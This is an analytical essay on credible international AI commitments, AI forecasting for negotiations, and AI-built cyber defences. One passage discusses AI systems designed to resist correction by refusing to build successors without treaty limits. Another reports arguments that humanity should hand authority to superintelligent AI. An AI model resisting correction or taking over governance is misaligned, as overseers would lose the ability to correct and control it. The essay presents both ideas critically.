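If the government gives up *m* in advance whatever it does later, trampling is worth *V* − *m* and restraint is worth −*m*, so trampling is better for any positive *V*, however large *m* is. Large sacrifices made in advance are therefore weak evidence of restraint, because an aggressive government would also make them to avoid an early war. Only a penalty for breaking the promise helps, and it has to match *V*, which may be enormous.

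Partial reassurance may still be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose the rival would lose 20 from a war and 100 from being trampled. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20%. To estimate that chance, it multiplies the probabilities that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that the United States would use it. If the rival puts each at 60%, the result is 21.6% and it attacks. If American promises lower only the probability of use, to 40%, the result is 14.4% and it doesn't attack.

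| Option | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and diplomacy | Breaking them damages the country's reputation | A dominant state may stop caring about its reputation |
| Respect for sovereignty in AI systems' instructions | The systems refuse to help trample another state | Refusals are hard to make reliable and hard to prove |
| Stronger oversight by Congress | The president must consult it before a first strike | Secret operations and legal exceptions |
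| Escrow | A third party holds assets and keeps them if the promise is broken | The assets may be worth too little, or the state may take them back |
| Active shields | Weapons that work only in response to an attack | Either side may deceive the sensors |
| Automatic degradation | A first strike disables the attacker's own key systems | A false alarm could cripple an innocent state |

The United States could start on the first three with little new technology. Each is weak alone, so Patell and Guest recommend combining them. The legal details matter, because a quick strike by AI systems might not be covered by a law like the bill proposed in 2014, which would have required consultation only before combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Some measures could also backfire. For example, special rules for AI-designed weapons suggest that such weapons are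 on the way.

Refusals built into AI systems leave some risks that better training won't remove. A system that refuses to plan an attack may still help with ordinary research that later yields a weapon, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse.

Escrow is the most interesting of the speculative options because a state that broke its promise would lose a valuable deposit. Money is a poor choice, since a sum that looks huge today may be trivial to a country made rich by AI. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips instead. The United States would house many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This arrangement could last indefinitely, whereas a state that gets its deposit back on a fixed date can wait until then to break its promise.

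Active shields need a trigger condition that both sides trust. It is difficult for a machine to determine whether someone has attacked its country, and each government would push for a test that it secretly knows how to fake. Checking whether a weapon is inside its permitted area is much easier, so weapons that switch themselves off in a rival's airspace are a more realistic goal. Automatic degradation needs an extraordinarily reliable alarm, because a detector with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm each day has a 31% chance of at least one within a year.

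### What programs can promise each other

Computer scientists and economists have studied an idealised version of such commitments. In the race between two developers, each got 3 if both took care, 1 if both raced and 4 for racing alone. Now suppose that each developer hands its decision to a computer program, and that each program can read the other's code before it acts. They play only once. Tennenholtz (2004) studied programs with this rule:

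*If the other program is identical to this one, take care. Otherwise, race.*

If both developers submit this program, both programs take care and each developer gets 3. If A submits anything else, B's program races and A gets at most 1. Neither developer can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The developers don't need a second round to punish cheating, because a program's code shows whether it would cheat. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the copy-checking program back to McAfee in 1984.

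Exact copying is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other race, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. If two governments wrote their programs separately, the programs would almost never match.

Later researchers designed programs that respond to what the other program will do instead of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses the logic of proofs to do this. In the simplest design, each program searches for a proof that the other will take care, then takes care if it finds one and races if it doesn't. This looks circular, since what each program does depends on the other.

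Löb's theorem breaks the circle. Under this theorem, a system of logic that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs take care". If there were a proof of it, each program would find the proof and take care, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both take care. The programs find that proof and cooperate. The 2016 paper extended this approach to programs with limited computing power.

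Oesterheld (2019) found a way to do without proofs. His program takes care unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs takes care unconditionally. Every layer above then copies that choice. A developer who submits a program that always races against this one gets 4 in 5% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.15 instead of the 3 from both taking care.

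Rival governments might well choose programs with different designs, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether such programs can cooperate. A program that searches for proofs can cooperate with one that simulates its counterpart. If there is a proof that both take care, the proof-searcher takes care and the simulator copies it, so Löb's theorem applies again.

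Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the equilibria of the ordinary game still exist. For example, if both developers submit programs that always race, neither gains by switching to another program. The developers still have to agree on which programs to use.

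The theory also assumes that nobody can change a program after the other side has read it, so a treaty's inspectors would have to prevent such changes. Large AI models are much harder to reason about than short programs, so proofs are more practical for the simple software around a model, such as a lock that blocks a certain command unless both governments have approved it.

### Threats, haste and bad bargains

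Anything that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. In Fearon's dispute over $100, war was worth $30 to each side. Suppose A installs an agent that will go to war unless A gets $69, and shows B the code. B can accept $31 or fight a war worth $30, so it accepts. If B installs such an agent first, B gets the $69. If each installs one before seeing the other's, they fight.

This creates a race to commit. Suppose A and B would split the money evenly if neither had committed. By committing, A gains $19 if B hasn't committed yet and loses only $1 if B has. A should therefore commit unless it is at least 95% sure that B already has. B's calculation is the same, so two careful governments could rush into a war that neither wants. A might even refuse to read B's code, because a threat works only on someone who knows about it.

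One defence is to commit in advance to rejecting greedy demands. If B's agent demands $69, refusing costs A only $1, and a rival that expects refusal has no reason to make the demand. But this works only if the two sides have similar ideas of what is greedy. If each thinks it deserves $60, a policy of rejecting unfair offers can also lead to war.

The ability to make binding promises can also expose a government to pressure. A government that cannot bind itself has a good excuse for refusing to try. Patell and Guest warn that once it can, rivals might use the threat of war to extract commitments that go far beyond respecting their sovereignty.

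Using AI agents to make promises binding may make a bad bargain hard to undo. Patell and Guest consider AI systems that refuse to help build any successor without the same limits, so that nobody can escape a promise by replacing the system. The limits, and any mistakes in them, could then outlast the people who chose them. Developers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, but this design deliberately resists correction. The same technique would also let a dictator make his own rules permanent.

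Expiry dates would reduce this danger with fairly little loss of protection. A rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs protection only for those ten years, and the parties can renew a treaty that is working. The leader's incentive to break free would return at expiry only if its lead had lasted longer than expected.

### Letting AI enforce the terms

An agent that refuses an order restrains only its own side. Some treaties might go further and let an AI system decide that a state has cheated and punish it, for example by shutting down its data centres. In November 2026, AI company leaders quarrelled publicly over whether people should give AI that kind of authority.

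In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI prevents disasters better than any person could, keeping control becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, though he had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they made them less well. Anthropic replied that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

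Rival executives had already spoken against the idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

*Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei used the same two words for handing governance to AI. He called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes. He has a more mixed view of letting AI complete tasks on its own, such as driving a car or designing a drug, and would consider limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused rivals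 of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans.

The denial did not convince everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks, and Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing can fairly be read as supporting a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record, but complains that no company has a workable alternative to a handover other than not building superintelligence. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Dean Ball of OpenAI says people in the industry accept the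 idea because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

The chief executives' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, and they leave room for treaty-following agents. Elected governments would choose the agents' limits and could repeal them. A machine that judges and punishes a country is governing it, even if the country once agreed to this, while an agent that declines an order is not governing anyone. Maas and Olasunkanmi also worry that a very capable AI legal reasoner could justify a wrong decision so well that no human reviewer would notice the error.

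But if human control lets a leader call off the penalty for cheating, the promise is weak again. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with this by making punishment the default. A complaint from any party started a countdown, after which United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An AI agreement could use a similar design. An AI system would present its evidence and start the countdown, a brief and reversible restriction on the accused state's chips would follow, and a human panel could lift it. The accused state's appointees should not be able to lift it alone.

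## Shared forecasts from AI

Even governments that could perfectly bind themselves to a deal may not reach one, because each expects to do better without it. Suppose A and B contest a prize of 100, and each would lose 10 in a conflict. A thinks it would win with 70% probability, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting and demands at least 60. B thinks it would win with 60% probability and demands at least 50. The demands add up to 110, so no split would satisfy both. If both agreed that A would win with 55% probability, A would accept 45 or more and B would accept 35 or more, so any split that gave A between 45 and 65 would work.

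They don't have to agree completely. If *x* and *y* are the two sides' estimates of their own chances, and *a* and *b* are their costs of conflict as fractions of the prize, a deal exists when

*x* + *y* − 1 ≤ *a* + *b*

The left-hand side measures the two governments' combined overconfidence. In the example it is 30%, while the costs add up to only 20%. If each government moved a third of the way towards the 55% forecast, A would put its chances at 65% and B at 55%. A would then demand 55 and B 45, which is just possible. So a forecaster that both governments only partly trust could still make a deal possible.

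Disagreement about the danger of AI works in a similar way. In the race experiment described earlier, restraint was the better choice only if the risk of losing everything was above about 13%. A trusted forecast of 20% would therefore give developers who had put the risk at 5% a reason to negotiate, but developers who had put it at 20% would lose that reason if the trusted forecast were 5%.

### How an AI forecaster works

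Leaders often ask questions so vague that forecasts answering them can't be scored. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a tool that would first turn a question such as "How good will British AI be in two years?" into several precise ones. A precise question might be whether two governments will sign a limit on training runs before July.

It might then follow a process like the one in *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which was developed at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents search the news separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has just read. A sensible starting point is the base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. If governments signed 4 out of 20 comparable agreements on time, the base rate is 20%. Each agent adjusts this for the evidence it has found, such as a planned summit, and gives a probability.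 Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, tells its bots to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

Separate runs of the same system can give very different forecasts, because one agent misses an important article or relies on the wrong base rate. Alur and colleagues found that a plain average of the forecasts was surprisingly hard to beat. When they asked another model to read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it gave outliers too much weight and did worse. A supervising agent that looked for where the others disagreed and ran new searches to settle those points did better. Suppose five agents answer 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 50%, for an average of 22%. The supervisor might discover that the agent at 50% had confused two treaties, and settle on 15%.

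The last step is calibration, which corrects systematic errors in the probabilities. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, they happen about 80% of the time. Language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, for example 60% when 85% would be right, so designers push them further from 50% by an amount that worked on past questions. One way is to raise the odds to a power. With a power of 1.5, a forecast of 15% becomes about 7%.

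Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, found no firm evidence that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models do. Language models are most useful when the evidence is in words, such as policy announcements. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that runs five trials for most questions but uses no language model for one economic database.

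Combining different models also improves forecasts. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), three different leading models became significantly more accurate after reviewing one another's forecasts, while identical models did not improve. This suits rival governments, since each would probably want to include a model from its own country.

### How accurate the forecasts are

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance to something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower is better, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster can expect 0.21 by answering 70% and 0.25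 by answering 90%.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI systems on their predictions of events that have not happened yet. Some questions come from databases of figures such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best AI model tested scored 0.101, while superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 (lower is better). A forecaster would get these scores by giving the correct answer to every question a probability of about 68% and 72%, respectively. AI had already overtaken the general public, whose median forecast had fallen from 2nd to 22nd place within a year.

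Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November. But in July, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on the market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

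The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers, although discussion and updating make their forecasts more accurate. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is reasonable.

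A more serious problem is that an AI system can do well on market questions by copying the market. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that reliably beat those prices. The Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. Copying is useless to governments in a secret negotiation, because there is no market price to copy.

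There is some evidence that AI forecasters do more than copy existing forecasts. Alur and colleagues tested their AI system on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market. The system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the market alone.

The Metaculus tournaments provide a cleaner comparison, because professional forecasters and bots answer the same new questions and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. The table gives the average score per question of a team of leading bots against a team of professionals, where zero means equal performance. The figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

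| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in the last two tournaments was small enough to be luck. The best individual forecasters are still human, though. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer tournament, down from nine in the spring. Adding weak bots to a team also lowers its score a lot. The ten best bots scored −0.26 together, while all 274 scored −12.08.

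In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) no longer holds the view, argued a year earlier, that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company. On 20 August, a bot was leading a Metaculus competition, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

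Human experts can still add to AI forecasts. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), superforecasters did better than the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races, though this is a small sample and the races are not independent of one another. An AI system that the Financial Times tested on US interest-rate decisions only matched the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices.

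Many earlier tests overstated how well AI can forecast because the answers leaked. Researchers often backtest a forecaster by asking about past events as if they were still in the future. But a model may have learned the outcome in training, or its search tool may return an article from after the supposed date of the forecast. Live tests such as ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid this problem, but they mostly cover events a few months away, while a treaty may have to last for decades.

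### What happens when people use AI forecasts

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six questions about future events and gave each an AI assistant. Some people's assistant followed the habits of superforecasters, while others' was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group used a weaker model that gave no forecasts. People with either of the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

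The deliberately flawed assistant helped a surprising amount, though one unusual question distorted the results. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. The control group also used a weaker model, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the advice and how much from the better model.

How people use the assistant may matter more. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) tested 77 people on live Polymarket questions. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

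| Forecaster | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 14.7 |
| AI alone, average of four models | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check a guess they had already made | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 3.8 |
| Market price | 3.5 |

The people who used AI to check an earlier guess did worse than people without AI, and worse than they would have done by answering 50% every time. Ming observed that they used the model to support their own reasoning instead of challenging it. That group and the group that reasoned back and forth each had only nine members. People adopted these styles on their own, so the styles may reflect differences between the people. Those who reasoned back and forth scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see another person's point of view.

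The result is preliminary, but it points to a familiar danger in government. Officials who consult a forecaster only after a minister has decided may use it to find support for the minister's view.

### Events with no track record

A forecaster can demonstrate within a few months that it is accurate about common events, but demonstrating this for rare events takes much longer. If it put the risk of war between two nuclear powers at 1% a year when the true risk was 5%, there would still be a 60% chance of ten years without a war. It would take 59 years without a war to rule out a 5% risk with 95% confidence, and the forecaster would be obsolete long before then.

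Governments would have to infer an AI's skill at predicting wars from its record on other questions, which is risky. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million forecasts from four platforms. Overall, the forecasts matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Forethought says that base rates help AI forecasters least with some of the questions that matter most, and that current models often fail to detect when a question is outside their experience.

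Governments considering a pause need a shared forecast of AI progress more than of any other subject, but Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. One miss he lists is from the summer of 2026, when they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and some experts doubt that forecasters have a general problem. But repeated misses in the same direction are a good reason not to base a treaty on a single forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

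### Forecasting what a treaty would do

Negotiators want to know what will happen if they sign and what will happen if they don't. Only one of these conditions will occur, so nobody can ever score the forecast for the other. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there think AI has since improved but is still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

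Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose relations between two powers are equally likely to become friendly or tense, and the risk of war is 5% if they are friendly and 25% if they are tense. The powers sign a treaty 80% of the time when relations are friendly and 20% of the time when they are tense, but the treaty has no effect on the risk of war. A perfect forecaster would still put that risk at 9% if they sign and 21% if they don't, because they are more likely to sign when relations are friendly. A negotiator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the treaty cuts the risk of war by more than half.

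To find the effect of the treaty, the forecaster has to compare cases in which everything else is the same. In this example, it would give separate forecasts for friendly and tense relations, and the apparent benefit would disappear. Ten such yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but not for AI. Alexander knows of at least one company trying something like this, but of no studies showing how well it works.

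In other fields, researchers can score such forecasts against the results of randomised trials. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) compares AI predictions with 3,068 results from 39 economics papers. More capable models seemed to do better, though fewer of the results were new enough to test them fairly. Researchers cannot score forecasts about treaties between superpowers this way, because nobody can assign treaties at random as economists can assign a policy to some villages and not others.

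Games are another option. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which several civilisations compete. They could save a game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the computer play on from there. Each version had a real outcome, so they could score both forecasts.

The models' ordinary forecasts in this game became less accurate the further ahead they looked. Nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns, the latter slightly worse than always answering 50%. They also underestimated the risk of severe losses. In a related analysis, when a model gave treasuries a 10% chance of ending below a certain level, they ended below it about half the time in the longest-range forecasts. Newer models may do better than these, which included GPT-5.1, but a rival government that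 adapts to what others do is probably harder to predict than the game's computer players, which follow fixed rules.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast about governments can change what they do. Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 60% chance of an attack, the threatened country reinforces its border, and no attack comes. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, which looks poor even if the forecast prevented a war. The forecaster could instead give the chance of an attack if nobody reacts, but that forecast can't be scored once somebody does.

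Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. In the race between two developers, if monitoring catches half of all cheating, each developer takes care only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If a forecaster they both trust gives a 30% chance that each will take care, both race, whereas if it gives a 70% chance, both take care. Either forecast earns a Brier score of 0.09, but each developer gets a payoff of 1 under the first and 3 under the second. Since the forecasts are equally accurate, choosing between them is a policy decision about whether the developers race or take care.

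Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, which researchers call performative prediction. Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the problems that still need work. It is less of a problem for questions the parties cannot influence much, such as how much computing a given algorithm needs, and those may be the best questions for rivals to start with.

If both sides believe a forecast, it can even cause a war. If B learns that A will soon be much stronger, B has the motive Fearon describes for attacking while it still can. B might have waited if the two sides had only suspected a shift in power.

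### Whether governments would accept the answer

In the example at the start of this section, suppose A and B agree to split the bargaining range down the middle. If the forecaster puts A's chance of winning at 55%, A gets 55. If it puts A's chance at 45%, A gets 45. Each percentage point is worth 1 to A, so A has a reason to dispute an unfavourable forecast even if its own generals think it is right. It could also commission a rival forecaster and supply it with carefully chosen evidence. (A forecaster that someone has deliberately slanted is a different danger.)

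The two sides could reduce this problem by choosing the models, the sources and the method before either knows the answer. Each could run its own copy and check that the results match. They could also start with hundreds of routine questions about trade, elections or chip production. A government that later rejected an unwelcome forecast would then have to explain why it had trusted the same system before.

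A shared forecast based on public information would not help with disagreements that come from secrets. A government with a hidden weapon will ignore such a forecast, and it may be right to. Two governments, A and B, could let a sealed forecaster read both sides' secret files and report only a probability, but even the probability would reveal something. If B had put A's chances of winning at 40% and the forecaster answered 80%, B would know that A was hiding an important strength. A could also plant plans for an imaginary weapon in its files to raise the probability.

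There is little evidence that governments act on forecasts, even accurate ones. Schoenegger and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that forecasts can influence policy debates. They also describe a competition to combine human and machine forecasts, run by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence services, in which one system did better than people alone. The competition shows that intelligence agencies want accurate forecasts, but not that a president or minister has changed a decision because of one. Alexander says politicians are hard to convince and expects people who work on AI safety to be much easier.

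Bridgewater has a clear reason to be interested in forecasting, since an investor who predicts interest rates correctly makes money. But an official who brings a minister an unwelcome forecast may damage their career even if the forecast turns out to be correct. Forethought therefore expects adoption to depend on finding someone inside each organisation who would personally benefit from promoting the forecasting tool.

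Governments could make forecasts harder to ignore by agreeing in advance how to respond to them. For example, a treaty could double the number of inspections whenever a jointly run forecaster put the risk of a secret training run above 20%. The extra inspections would then start without a new political decision. But each side would gain from influencing the forecast, and the extra inspections might deter the cheating that the forecaster had predicted, making it seem less accurate than it was.

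## AI-built defences that reduce the need for agreement

A good vaccine protects people from a virus no matter who releases it, including groups that never signed a biological weapons treaty and so are not restrained by it. The more AI improves such defences, the less it matters that some states or groups stay outside an agreement.

Suppose each of 50 actors has a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The table shows how much an agreement and a defence would each reduce this chance.

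| Measure | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Agreement that fully restrains 40 of the 50 | 18% |
| Defence that stops 90% of attempts | 9.5% |
| Both | 2% |

The agreement would have to restrain 45 of the 50 actors to do about as well as the defence.

These figures assume that the actors behave independently, that each makes at most one attempt a year, and that the defence has the same 90% chance of stopping every attempt. If each hostile actor could make ten attempts a year, it would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once, and the defence would lower the yearly risk only from 64% to 48%. Repeated attempts are much easier for someone breaking into computers than for someone making a biological virus. Independence is also doubtful, because an attacker who finds a weakness can tell others about it.

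### Whether more investment favours the defender

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. In its simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. AI could have a similar effect by making each side's effort more effective.

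Suppose, for example, that a program has ten flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each independently have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw they find unless the defender has already found and fixed it.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw, if the defender fixes all it finds | Attacker has a usable flaw, if the defender fixes half in time |
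|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9.5% | Over 99% |

Better searching eventually makes the program safe if the defender fixes every flaw it finds, but if the defender fixes only half of them in time, better searching by both sides never helps it. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, a mathematical model from October 2026, likewise treats finding flaws and patching them as separate bottlenecks. It also covers the opposite failure, in which defenders patch fast enough but attackers find flaws faster than they do.

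In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme of defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It means speeding up technologies that protect people without helping them to dominate others, such as secure software, vaccines and indoor air cleaning. Buterin also sees a political benefit, because people who can protect themselves depend less on a powerful central authority for safety.

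Many technologies help both attackers and defenders. An AI system that finds software flaws, for example, helps owners fix them but also helps intruders exploit them. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin went beyond defence and proposed preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. Governments would have to agree to this, and compliance would be hard to verify.

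### Finding flaws and writing patches

Software is the best test of these ideas so far. To defend it, someone must find a flaw, the program's maintainers must write a patch, and users must install it. An attacker must find the flaw and build an exploit, a method of using the flaw to break in.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the first two steps in its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems in the final found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, or 68%, up from 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

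The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs. Six of the 18 flaws were in C, the language of most operating systems, and the teams patched none of those.

Project Glasswing was a much larger effort with a stronger model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also searched open-source code itself and found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on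 billions of devices, that would have let an attacker run a convincing copy of a bank's website.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the new model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence for an advance in finding flaws was weaker. In May, serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations may simply have searched harder. The clearest advance was therefore in building exploits, the skill that attackers need. Defenders can use it too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI thought the model's main benefits to defenders were fewer false alarms and a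 better idea of which flaws to fix first.

One of Epoch AI's examples is encouraging for defenders. The model made five reports about curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that several AI tools had already scanned, and only one was a genuine security flaw, of low severity. This result would fit the bottom of the table's middle column, where so few flaws are left that even a strong model finds little. It could also mean that the model was no better than the earlier tools, which is how curl's lead maintainer read it.

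Writing a patch that survives a determined attacker is harder than passing a test. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, gave AI systems the same 209 known memory flaws to attack and to repair:

| System's model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

Only one result favours repair, and the difference is small enough to be chance. It comes from weaker attacks rather than better repair, since GPT-5.3-Codex repaired slightly fewer flaws than GPT-5.5. In five other software environments, where no solution was public, repair scored higher in two and attack in three.

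Heldt and colleagues then let attackers respond to the defenders' changes. In 117 rounds the defender changed the program's code first, and the attacker won 115 of them. The attacker also won if the repair broke the program, so the 115 wins may include faulty repairs. The attacker had the advantage of reading the patch, though anyone can do that with open-source software. In a separate analysis, a different exploit still worked in 92 of 524 tests after a defender had blocked the original one.

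Defenders have done better in other contests. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 in which AI defenders patched 54.3% of flaws, while AI attackers exploited 28.3%. The gap was no longer statistically significant when defenders also had to keep the service running and prevent every intrusion, as they would at a hospital or bank. This evidence shows no lasting lead for either side, so a government could not yet count on a defence as good as the 90% in the first example.

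### Getting patches to users

Checking and patching software flaws now takes longer than finding them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, including some unchecked ones, and maintainers had patched 629, about 12% of those reported.

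Some of the reports were recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without announcing it. Even so, more than 32,000 possible flaws had not reached anyone who could repair them. Schneier, responding to the first results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its claims. The flaws may also be less serious than the early totals suggest. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% of the same findings that way.

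Much of the delay comes from working out what a report means. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, says each one takes hours to days to assess and rarely includes a fix, although the fix is usually quick once he knows the flaw is real. Many AI reports were once nonsense, but Stenberg's complaint in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) is that they are now good enough to need careful reading. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

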